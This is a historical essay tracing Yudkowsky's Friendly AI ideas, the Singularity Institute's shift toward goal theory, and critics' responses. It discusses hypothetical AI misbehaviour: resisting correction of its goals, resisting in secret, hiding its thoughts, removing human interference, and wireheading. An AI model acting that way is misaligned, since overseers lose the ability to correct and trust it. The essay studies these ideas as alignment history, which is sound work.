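Two days later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined that he and Bostrom had each built an AI. The two AIs were identical except that Bostrom's had a built-in goal, "maximize joy", with no justification, while Yudkowsky's had an interim goal system and a belief connecting pleasure with whatever was good. At first they would make the same choices.

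Each AI would then redesign itself. Yudkowsky had realised that day that a goal is a kind of shortcut that saves a mind from working out, in every new situation, why a result is worth having. A self-improving AI might notice this too and replace its goals with a more efficient system. Yudkowsky's AI could keep its goals through the redesign because the reasons for them were spread throughout its knowledge, so it could rebuild any it lost. Bostrom's AI might decide that a goal without a reason was left over from a bad design and leave it out of the new one. It might then run on whatever other commands it had, or assemble new goals from knowledge that nobody had prepared for that purpose.

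This is a good argument against giving an AI unexplained goals, but not against giving it goals at all. Bostrom could have added an explanation of why joy matters. Yudkowsky had also supplied a value, because his AI needed the belief about pleasure to make the same choices as Bostrom's, but he stated it as a belief with reasons instead of a command. He conceded that either AI would have "screamed for advice" before changing its goals if its designer had been at all careful.

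One member doubted that distributing goals made sense for a single concentrated mind. Replying to Yudkowsky's comparison, he argued that a central store of goals keeps the whole system moving in the same direction. Yudkowsky did want the AI to have some precautions from the start, but as facts for it to know. In March 1999, he gave an example from an unpublished section of his paper: "Tampering with the goal system needs a human to look it over".

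That month Dan Fabulich attacked the step that the rest of the argument depended on. *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Fabulich, 1999) pointed out that "some goals have value" and "no goals have value" leave out the possibility that a goal has value for one agent but not for another. An AI might correctly want to break him down for spare parts, and he might correctly want it not to. If so, he would be right not to support building it. Unlike the case in which nothing matters, this possibility cannot be dropped from the calculation, because the right answer for people would differ from the right answer for the AI.

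Yudkowsky replied the same morning that his account of interim goals was out of date. He said the AI only had to assume that one option was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI". He had separated interim goals from objective morality, and the Prime Directive now read "Maintain choices as the holistic function of reasoning." This change made the system easier to defend as engineering, but it removed the reason to expect a good outcome. If the AI's choices are correct only for the AI, people have no reason to leave its goals to chance.

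### A default in case there was nothing to find

Yudkowsky released a 180-kilobyte revision of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in May 2000, and by September he was referring members to version 2.2. That month he told Samantha Atkins that he still thought an AI could run without any initial goals. But unlike two years earlier, he now believed that programmers could give it default goals to follow if life turned out to have no objective meaning.

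This puts something in the place of the zero in his earlier calculation:

expected advantage of A over B = *p* × (difference in objective value) + (1 − *p*) × (difference according to the default goals)

The second term no longer disappears, and somebody has to decide what goes into it. That term might also determine nearly everything the AI did at first, because an AI that knows nothing about objective value has no estimate for the first term and would have to rely on the defaults until it learned more.

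Yudkowsky was confident that such an AI would be stable because he had gone through the same change himself. When he believed that interim goals were enough, he would have professed no others. He later adopted a system with one part for objective morality and another for subjective morality, and he took this change as some evidence that an AI with both parts would not collapse back into having only interim goals. But one person's change of mind is weak evidence about a machine that he expected to be very unlike a person.

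Atkins argued that any intelligent system, evolved or not, might rebel if it saw other minds blocking its goals. Yudkowsky accepted the logic but not the conclusion. He argued that if people interfered with an AI that wanted to be friendly to them, it would remove the interference rather than the people, because harming them would defeat its purpose. He therefore expected it to become independent of human interference. He did not say in that message what would happen if people interfered because they had noticed a mistake in the AI's goals.

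They also disagreed about how an AI could understand people. Yudkowsky thought humans need sympathy to understand each other because they can't simulate emotions in the abstract. An AI with the "source code" for emotions could simulate them without having any. In reply, a participant in the thread doubted that the AI could get this source code or understand how people feel "without at least uploading a few". If that was right, making the AI-first route safe would require part of the human-first route.

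Yudkowsky told Atkins that he ought to drop everything and write a web page about Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to be benevolent and stay that way. He said he could produce a complete set of instructions for one immediately if he had to, but only by taking dangerous shortcuts, mostly relying temporarily on trustworthy humans.

Two weeks later, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) posed two design problems to the list. He started with an AI that does everything for the sake of friendliness. Most of what it learns, such as how to play chess, would be the same if it were hostile. Its knowledge of chess and programming would become detailed while its idea of friendliness stayed simple and brittle. Later versions might then prioritize the parts that had grown.

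His other problem, which his reply to Atkins had left open, was how programmers who made a mistake in an AI's goals could get it to let them correct the mistake. Changing the goals would interfere with achieving its current ones, so the AI would have a reason to resist. As a bonus question, he asked how programmers could detect an AI that had realised it should resist in secret. He ruled out patches for particular cases and wanted answers that followed from the basic design. AI safety researchers now call a system that accepts such corrections "corrigible". The question could hardly have arisen in 1998, because the programmers weren't supposed to have given the AI any goals.

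### *Creating Friendly AI*

On 15 June 2001 the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's nearly book-length answer, *Creating Friendly AI*. By then he thought humanity's future depended on getting an AI to benefit people and not harm them. The solution had to keep working however intelligent the AI became, so it could not rely on the AI being stupid or believing something false.

Yudkowsky recommended making pessimistic assumptions, as an engineer does. Someone cautiously forecasting a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. He wanted designers of a Friendly AI to prepare for a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human to superhuman intelligence within weeks or hours. He also wanted them to assume that the AI could rewrite its own goals, hide its thoughts and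 build nanotechnology, and that they had made fundamental philosophical errors. He thought a hard takeoff was also the most likely outcome.

The design distinguishes supergoals, which an AI wants for themselves, from subgoals, which it wants only as means. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, taking an action is worth 14.81 more to the AI than not taking it. An event with an 83 per cent chance of making the action possible is therefore worth 83 per cent as much, or 12.29. If the action's advantage falls to 10.06, the event's value falls to 8.35. The event is valuable only because it could make the action possible, so if the action became pointless, the AI would no longer want either.

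What an AI does therefore depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. An AI whose goal is to wet a sponge will set it on fire if it believes fire makes sponges wet. Once it learns that water does this and fire doesn't, it will use water, even though its goal hasn't changed.

### Why it would not want what people want

Yudkowsky thought that most stories about hostile or loyal machines gave them human social instincts. To explain where such instincts come from, he described a blob of chemicals that drifts in a primeval sea and works best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit. A mutation makes its membrane twitch, which lets it swim to places with more food. A later mutation makes it change direction when it gets too hot. After enough mutations, the blob's descendants stay at a comfortable temperature, although no blob decided to and nobody designed them to.

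Human motives developed in a similar way. Each part of the brain is there because it once helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, and Yudkowsky called the resulting system of goals a "godawful mess". A designed mind would not have this history, so programmers should not expect selfishness or a desire for revenge to appear unless they put them there. He argued that people are right to fear anyone with too much power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, but that an AI without that tendency might have enormous power and never use it in a way that anyone minded.

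The same reasoning implies that a designed mind will not have compassion or guilt by default, because these evolved too. Like the imaginary paperclip maker, it could harm people without any human motive. If Yudkowsky was right, an AI was less likely to rebel out of resentment, but its designers would have to provide whatever would make it care about people.

Yudkowsky did not think a long list of prohibitions would be enough. He divided the work on Friendly AI into content (what the AI decides in particular cases), acquisition (how it learns to decide) and structure (what makes it want to learn). He thought AI researchers would have to solve most of the acquisition problem anyway before they had an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that only the structural problem was unique to Friendly AI.

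He also argued that designing the structure was a smaller job than supplying the content. Genes hold a limited amount of information about how to wire the brain's memory system, which then stores a lifetime of memories. Similarly, designers might specify a limited structure through which the AI could learn an unlimited amount about right and wrong. With a good enough structure, he wrote, even a programmer who answered the AI's moral questions by gut instinct might produce the same AI as an expert.

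### Correcting a mistaken goal

Yudkowsky considered programmer error "nearly certain", so he thought the AI had to be able to recover from it. He imagined a country where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road people should drive on. Each party says its preferred side is morally right, but both want fewer accidents and ultimately care about human life.

Suppose the programmers of a traffic-control AI are Sinisters and tell it to send cars to the left. If they make this a supergoal, the AI will keep doing it even after learning that driving on the right is safer. If they make it a subgoal of reducing accidents, the AI will correct their mistake by switching sides when it learns this.

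But "reduce accidents" might also be a mistake. The AI could prevent many minor collisions by closing the road to a hospital, but patients would die because ambulances could not get through. To recover from this error, the AI has to treat its supergoal as an uncertain description of what the programmers were trying to achieve, and their words as evidence about that goal rather than its definition. *Creating Friendly AI* calls this "external reference semantics".

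Here is how that could work, with invented numbers. The AI gives a 70 per cent chance to the hypothesis that its programmers really want as few accidents as possible, and 30 per cent to the hypothesis that they want to save lives and mentioned accidents as a rough guide. It proposes closing the hospital road, and they object. The AI had expected an objection with a probability of 5 per cent on the first hypothesis and 95 per cent on the second. By Bayes's rule, the chance that they want to save lives is now:

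(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.285 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 89%

The AI drops the plan and starts counting lives. If it had been certain that accidents were all that mattered, the objection could not have changed its mind. It would have seen the programmers as an obstacle and had a reason to stop them from editing its goals. An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to welcome the correction, because it helps the AI do what it was trying to do all along. This was Yudkowsky's answer to the question he had posed the previous September.

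He wanted the AI to be able to do the right thing even if all the programmers were wrong about what that was. If somebody later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a completely different philosophy, an ideal AI would redesign itself to match. It would respect the programmers' intentions, including their intention that it not depend on them.

The difficulty is in the 5 and the 95 per cent. To learn from an objection, the AI needs to know why people object to things. If it thought the programmers were objecting because they were tired or sentimental, it would learn nothing about hospitals. If it became certain that it understood their purpose better than they did, it would have no reason to let them correct it, even though it might be wrong. The design therefore needs a correct method for interpreting mistakes, and fallible people have to write it. As Yudkowsky argued,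 this may still be easier than writing a complete list of what is good, but the method has to work before the AI is too powerful to fix.

For the content of the AI's goals, Yudkowsky assumed what he called "volition-based Friendliness". The AI would avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to prevent them, and help people get what they asked for. This left most, but not all, moral questions to the individuals concerned. Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* describes a society in which nobody can interfere with a citizen without consent, even if the citizen has become too insane to ask for help. Yudkowsky asked how the society defined consent and why the citizen had not authorised help in advance.

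Members of the list also disagreed about what Friendliness required. In April 2002 they discussed whether a superintelligence might save computing power by secretly uploading people who had refused and letting them live on in a simulation of their old lives. Yudkowsky thought this violated Friendliness. Corbin (2002), in *Definitions of friendliness?*, disagreed and said everyone would be better off, "whether they realize it or not". He argued that they would be safe from death and would probably face fewer everyday annoyances, such as red lights on the way to work.

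### Whose morality the AI would learn

Two months later, Leitl asked where an AI's moral rules were supposed to come from, as part of the June 2002 argument in which he proposed restricting AI research. He predicted that a very small group would write what it believed was the current consensus into an AI, then impose that consensus on everyone through a "despot proxy".

Yudkowsky agreed that this would be wrong. He wrote that any personal influence by the programmers was undue when humanity's future was at stake. A vote would not solve the problem either, because two thirds of the thinking beings on Earth could be mistaken, or have no right to impose their view on the rest. He wanted an AI that could do moral philosophy for itself. In another message that day, he added that nobody should be able to tell from looking at the AI that its programmer had enjoyed Terry Pratchett's novels.

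Leitl wanted a more concrete answer. "Tell me where you derive your action constraints from," he wrote, and said that morality was not absolute and there was no "Single Golden Way to Do It". Yudkowsky asked whether that was an objective principle or just Leitl's opinion. He argued that if Leitl expected other members to accept the claim, Leitl had to be appealing to something they all had in common. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that watched Leitl make the claim, Yudkowsky decide whether to accept it, and the other members decide whether they wanted Yudkowsky to accept it. The AI might learn what gave the argument its force, and could then judge other arguments the same way.

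On 9 June Leitl listed his questions, starting with where the AI's "ethics metric" would come from. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would study its programmers' moral judgements and work out the process that had produced them. It would adopt that process rather than the judgements, and express it in terms that were not specific to the programmers, who would serve only as examples of human beings. Yudkowsky added that if Leitl was saner than he was, an AI he had built should have no special reason to listen to him over Leitl.

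A programmer might, for example, judge a hundred cases fairly but become harsher when tired. An AI that copied the judgements would copy the harshness too, but one that understood where they came from could keep the concern for fairness and ignore the tiredness, as the programmer would want. It could also keep improving its judgements, as people do, which was a reasonable reply to Leitl's fear that a fixed consensus would make society stagnate.

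It did not entirely remove the programmers' influence. Many different processes could have produced the same hundred judgements, and somebody has to decide how the AI chooses between them. Whether harshness is an error or a sincere moral belief is itself a moral question. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn from the programmers which parts of their morality it should learn, but it would need some way of learning before it could do that. He also assumed that people's moral reasoning is similar enough underneath for a few programmers to stand in for everyone. But Corbin and Yudkowsky had both thought hard about uploading people without their consent and reached opposite conclusions.

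Leitl wrote that his only instructions to an AI about to take off would be emergency shutdown or a "liberal application of high explosive". Yudkowsky replied by asking how Leitl would justify that to the AI, or to another human.

### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

By 2004 Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn from all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, May 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

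An AI would have to predict what people would want under much larger changes than learning what is in a box. Yudkowsky described humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were better people by our own standards, and "had grown up farther together". Each condition deals with a different way in which people can be wrong about what they want:

- **Knowing more** corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's.
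- **Thinking faster** finds better methods. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer three ropes and a teddy bear.
- **Being better people** removes wishes that people would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI should not count the murder as something Fred wants.
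- **Growing up together** includes what people would learn from one another, so that the AI does not predict what each would become alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky named three things that could weaken the case for acting. "Spread" is uncertainty about what a person would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

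Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people shared them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicted an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. It should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they had. If the predictions were too chaotic, a young AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

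The proposal was meant to solve two problems. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* emphasises that programmers who write down what people say they want will leave things out or get them wrong. Leitl had objected that programmers have no right to choose for everyone else. Yudkowsky proposed to solve both problems by defining the goal through a procedure applied to humanity, and letting the result revise the procedure. In June 2004, he told SL4 that the collective volition would be the same function that made decisions about the AI's own code, and might replace the AI with something else entirely.

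This brought the AI-first plan unexpectedly close to the human-first one. Den Otter and More had wanted people to become more intelligent and then decide what to do. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what more intelligent people would decide, without creating any. If it predicted far enough ahead, he wrote, it might be consulting a Power. The AI would get its values from people after all, but by calculating them rather than by starting out as a person.

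The calculation would have to be extremely good. People who enhance themselves can change their minds along the way and complain about the results. An error in a prediction might go unnoticed, because people could not easily check a wish they were not yet able to understand. Yudkowsky knew how dangerous the idea would be if humans used it. He wrote that if Fred had heard the argument and still disagreed, nobody should believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition. He thought an AI needed different rules because it would not share the human tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good".

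The procedure could also give answers that he had rejected in 2002. He had said that uploading people against their will violated Friendliness. But the AI might have grounds to do this if nearly everyone would come to agree with Corbin after learning more. The requirement for strong agreement before positive action makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### What the proposal left unsolved

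Yudkowsky had reservations about the proposal from the start. He joked that it should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He later added, "Actually, it took two days", though he still thought the text was roughly right. He called his measures of spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Yudkowsky's larger reservation was that the hard part of Friendly AI was building a machine that pursued the intended goal, not choosing a good one. He compared people who argued about the choice to revolutionaries who spend their days in cafés writing constitutions. Without a technical solution, the designer's intentions would make no difference to the outcome. Even with well-meaning programmers, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and one whose goal was to have its users press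 a reward button might fill the same space with ever larger records of its reward. The 2004 proposal did not solve this problem.

He thought that keeping an AI's goal the same while it rewrote itself would be relatively easy, at least in theory. But *Singularity FAQ*, a later introduction to the subject, described building an AI that keeps its goal through self-improvement as perhaps the main difficulty, though a reader called this unwarranted. People were still debating the problem Yudkowsky had raised in 1999 with his two imaginary AIs, but by now everyone in the discussion assumed that the AI should have a goal worth keeping.

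### The institute's new mission

The institute's descriptions of its work changed more slowly than Yudkowsky's theory. In January 2000, six months before the institute opened, *The Plan to Singularity* called for building a seed AI as fast as possible and letting it decide what to do next. The institute was still waiting for tax-exempt status in January 2001. After receiving it, the institute listed Friendly AI as one of three subjects it was studying and, according to an announcement preserved in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, was starting to promote Friendly AI to other projects. But its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first transhuman AI.

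*Creating Friendly AI* followed that June. It made the AI's goals a condition of success, but the institute still planned to build an AI. Yudkowsky later recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had not said "Stop" in 2001, even after noticing the problem.

By May 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer favoured speed for its own sake. In 2000 he had wanted an AI industry partly because it would encourage chip makers to build faster computers. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wrote that "More computing power helps not at all" with Friendly AI, and that faster computers made it easier for people who did not understand what they were doing to wipe out humanity. He now wanted the technical problem of Friendly AI solved before anybody built a self-improving AI by trial and error.

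By November 2005, descriptions of the institute had changed to put theory before building an AI. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a short profile on an encyclopedia blog, gave its goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and then implementing it as software. MIRI's 2024 account places the change at about 2003, which falls between these documents. In a remark quoted in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, Yudkowsky also dismissed his own writing from before about 2003 as the work of "me as a kid".

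In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a later paper for the institute, Muehlhauser and Helm considered programming an AI to want what people want before it became too powerful to control. They emphasised the obstacle that "it is difficult to specify what we want".

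## How much the debate explains the field's priorities

The argument over uploading may explain why the institute turned to machine goals. Yudkowsky had rejected uploading as too slow and restrictions as unworkable. That left building AI, and anyone who builds an AI has to decide what goals to give it. As this explanation would lead us to expect, the institute largely worked on goals and defended that work by ruling out the alternatives. The explanation fits the timing less well, because Yudkowsky settled on AI years before he started working on its goals.

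### What the institute produced

MIRI lists twenty publications from 2001 to 2010. One of them, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), appears under 2007, when the book containing it came out. The list leaves out web pages and projects, so the table adds the main ones from *Yudkowsky*, the 2005 encyclopedia profile, and *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings and activities.

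| Main subject | Publications | Other documents and projects |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of an AI | 8 | 4 |
| Design of an AI, including decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Forecasting and economics | 5 | 0 |
| Uploading or human enhancement | 1 | 0 |
| Policy | 1 | 0 |
| General introductions, human reasoning and outreach | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 17 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Counting Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter as a general introduction, and a 2010 paper on the drives of AIs as forecasting, would give six publications on goals, the same number as on forecasting. Adding the institute's 2010 overview and its two papers on the theory of rational choice to the goals category instead would give eleven. Policy and human enhancement hardly appear in any of these counts. The only paper on uploading discussed how populations of copied minds might evolve, not how to make an upload, and the only policy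 paper was about arms control.

Fifteen of the twenty publications date from 2009 and 2010. Yudkowsky wrote the five earlier ones alone, three of which were about goals. The institute did not announce a second official researcher, Michael Wilson, until June 2004. An explanation of the institute's priorities for most of the decade therefore has to explain Yudkowsky's.

### Why choosing AI was not enough

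Yudkowsky defended his choice of AI by comparing it with the alternatives. In a late 1998 message, he called a seed AI a "quick kill" and treated human enhancement as the fallback, with methods ranging from software that pools people's judgements to brain surgery.

Yudkowsky gave a more practical reason in a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader later quoted in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that he would like to see organisations pursue human enhancement, and he offered them every idea he had collected while "searching through general Singularity strategies" if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year and find a way past the US Food and Drug Administration. He said the Singularity Institute was "for Artificial Intelligence" because nobody had done this and computers kept getting faster.

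Yudkowsky was still making the comparison years later, in an interview with the science writer John Horgan titled *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said that merging people with machines was like putting a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, which engineers could not begin to do until a century after the first cars. He also doubted that any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

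These passages explain why he worked on AI, but not why he worked on its goals. By January 2000 he had already rejected uploading, and he still planned to build a seed AI quickly and let it decide what to do. Den Otter, by contrast, expected a superhuman AI to be hostile, but he concluded that people should upload themselves first, and he never took up the design of an AI's goals. Leitl shared den Otter's fear and wanted to restrict research.

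Goal specification could become the central problem only for someone who believed both that AI would come first and that it would not become good by itself. Yudkowsky's arguments about dates and deadlines gave him a reason to believe AI would come first, but he still had to change his mind about whether it would become good by itself.

### A fallback for a meaningless universe

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about how this happened. *That Tiny Note of Discord* places the beginning in 2000. At the time he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, so nobody could have a legitimate reason to fight over it. Then it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. They would have a motive to support a rival project that respected this wish, which would create the conflict he had ruled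 out.

Yudkowsky also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die. He felt that people who helped him for altruistic reasons should get what they expected. He began working out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, expecting this to repair a small hole in his theory. The technical work made him think about morality in detail for the first time, and he gradually stopped believing the theory.

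Messages from the time support this account. In September 2000 he told Samantha Atkins about default goals an AI could follow if it found no objective meaning. But he wrote the posts years later, as lessons in admitting mistakes, and may have made the stages neater than they were.

The 2008 account credits nobody on Extropians with the objection. Yet Fabulich had made a very similar one in March 1999, when he argued that he would be right not to support an AI whose correct choices were bad for him. Den Otter insisted for much of that summer that his own survival mattered to him, whether or not it mattered objectively. Yudkowsky may have reached the idea alone, but he had already met people who opposed his project for this reason. The debate may therefore have influenced him more by showing him that other people stood to lose from his project than by discrediting uploads.

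*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes what followed. While Yudkowsky's plan depended on an AI discovering the right goals, he couldn't doubt that it would without doubting the whole plan. Once he had Friendly AI as a "contingency plan", he could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent. This made it easier to change his mind, but it also let him keep most of the strategy he had built on the old belief. He gave up his open-source project but still intended to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

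He gave up that intention in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Looking back at his 1997 proposals, he saw what they would have done if anybody had carried them out, and decided he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI. Until then, he had often answered calls for caution by warning that less careful projects would win. He now thought that having the best available project would not help if his own AI killed everyone.

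He had used that argument about careless rivals against den Otter in 1999 and against Leitl as recently as June 2002. He had to abandon part of the AI-first case to put the theory of goals ahead of building an AI. His earlier arguments for speed had therefore helped to delay the institute's turn to theory, even though his arguments for AI had helped to cause it.

### Bostrom's separate route

Bostrom arrived at the same priority without ruling out uploads. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he called the selection of a superintelligence's top-level goal "of the utmost importance". He reasoned that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible, and might be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing it. He recommended a philanthropic goal that gave at least every human a significant share of the benefits, and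 warned against building a machine that served only its builders.

Bostrom also argued that a friendly goal would last. A true friend would not turn himself into someone who wanted to hurt you, and a machine with a clear top goal would avoid replacing it because doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved. In February 1999, Yudkowsky had predicted that an AI might discard a goal supplied by Bostrom while redesigning itself. By 2010 the institute had adopted Bostrom's view. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and expected him to refuse it because taking it would make his existing goals less likely to be achieved.

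Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI*, but he did not get the basic idea from it. He had told Yudkowsky in December 1998 that a superintelligence's makers would need to give it a desire to be good. If either man influenced the other on this point, Bostrom more likely influenced Yudkowsky. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* the following year.

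So people could work on goals without first rejecting uploads. But Bostrom had been part of the same conversations, and he also wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. He argued that a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the risks of both. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

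Suppose, as an invented example, that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, people have a 70 per cent chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, their chance is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. But if researchers use the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent, the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and delaying superintelligence is slightly better. Care and speed can therefore conflict, and Bostrom did not say in the paper how to weigh them.

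### What the institute could afford

Money helps explain why the institute studied machine goals through theory. Yudkowsky thought an enhancement programme would need $100 million a year just to get started. In February 2011, the institute's staff told Karnofsky (2011) that its total spending was about $500,000 a year. A single researcher could work on the theory of machine goals without a laboratory, patients or regulatory approval.

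The donors are a less convincing explanation, although the institute depended heavily on a few of them. In 2007 it received $323,000 from three people, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel later gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it raised in the year before Karnofsky's interview. But the 2011 review dates the rise in large gifts to 2006, when the institute had already made goals its main subject. The 2005 profile describes most donors as transhumanists and futurists who considered rogue AI a greater threat than nuclear, biological or nanotechnological weapons. People with that fear had a reason to choose this institute, so their money may have helped it keep priorities it already had.

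Atkins's money came early enough to have had an influence, but nothing in the 2008 account suggests that Atkins asked for the change. Yudkowsky had personal reasons to continue with AI, since he had wanted to build one from the beginning, and studying its goals let him stay in the subject after he had decided it was dangerous. He also had a reason not to stop work on a design, because by his account anyone in the field who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status immediately.

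### The work that nobody did

The institute argued explicitly against regulation. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quoted a prediction in *Creating Friendly AI* that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky had added that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make their AIs friendly.

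Hibbard replied that the researchers would not be in charge. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by these organisations, not on $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, and he wanted a public agency to monitor them. He drafted a regulation at the institute's request. His forecast about computers was good, although the companies that own the largest ones today also employ many researchers who care about safety.

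The institute did give reasons for neglecting policy, but its founder, Yudkowsky, had developed his case against regulation before he began to worry about AI. He recalled in 2008 that when he first accepted that AI could be dangerous, he repeated the arguments he already used to defend other technologies. He still considered most of them correct, but no longer expected scientists or private companies to do much better than governments. Those arguments would have been familiar to the young libertarians James Hughes found among the Extropians.

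The evidence from brain research is mixed. Yudkowsky had argued that enhancement was too slow, expensive and legally difficult. But by 2010 the institute wanted neuroscientists to study how to emulate people with known motivations, and social scientists to consider laws for emulated people. It described itself as too small to do all the research it recommended. In a note on Karnofsky's interview, a staff member mentioned that some visiting fellows had worked on intelligence augmentation.

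The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) suggests that money was not the only obstacle to work on regulation. If its annual fundraising grew by $500,000, the institute planned to hire two more full-time researchers, run a summer programme for mathematics and programming prodigies, offer prizes and invite visiting professors. None of these plans was specifically about regulation or brains. The extra money could have paid several people to study policy, though it would not have paid for brain surgery.

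The institute also avoided the machine learning of the day. In 2001 it launched Flare, the programming language in Yudkowsky's original plan, but abandoned it within a year. Yudkowsky later wrote that the theory in *Levels of Organization* was no use for building an AI from scratch. Hibbard had complained that the institute's account of intelligence relied on Bayesian reasoning and neglected reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The staff told Karnofsky that they were wary of patents and commercial products because releasing knowledge generally useful for building AI could be dangerous. He replied that they could still prove their insights in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation. The staff broadly disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question.

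This fit their beliefs, but it left them without working systems to test their theories on. The AI researcher Shane Legg had warned Yudkowsky about this in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg thought people trying to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that somebody else would build a powerful AI before they finished. Yudkowsky replied that making an AI friendly and building it were the same problem, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". He said researchers who kept watching their rivals would never see what the problem required.

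### Critics and historians

Some critics have looked for the explanation in the participants' shared ideology. In *A Superlative Schema* (Carrico, 2007), the rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico argued that talk of superintelligence had taken over the emotional appeal of an all-knowing God. In his scheme, extreme longevity and other enhanced powers replaced omnipotence, and limitless abundance replaced perfect goodness. He thought this turned political questions, which people with different interests have to settle together, into a technical project for a would-be elite.

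An anonymous commenter objected that people need some picture of the future to choose well in the present. The commenter argued that if five-year-olds had a substantial chance of living for a thousand years and fifty-year-olds did not, that would affect whose deaths a health programme should prevent. Carrico answered that he did not oppose foresight, but wanted many competing scenarios based on present struggles rather than a single ideal that everyone had to work towards.

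When Horgan made a similar criticism, calling the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied more bluntly that nobody can forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people". Whether an AI can keep improving itself depends on how algorithms work, and some people would be escapists either way. This defends the forecast well, but Carrico also made a claim about politics, and the institute's single policy paper in ten years supports him. Carrico's religious comparison fits Yudkowsky's beliefs in 1999 better than the later work on goals, which began when Yudkowsky stopped expecting a superintelligence to be good.

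In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence back to twentieth-century eugenics through several overlapping movements, including Extropianism, transhumanism and effective altruism. They argued that these movements shared utopian aims, and that engineers should build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead of general intelligence. The personal connections they describe are real, and the movements' ideology helps explain why anybody was discussing superintelligence in 1999. But den Otter, More and Yudkowsky were all transhumanists, so transhumanism cannot explain why one of them worked on machine goals and the others preferred to enhance people.

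Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepted much more of the institute's case but still recommended against donating. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at them. In the comments, he complained that the arguments for such charities sounded equally good regardless of the facts, the proposals or the people involved.

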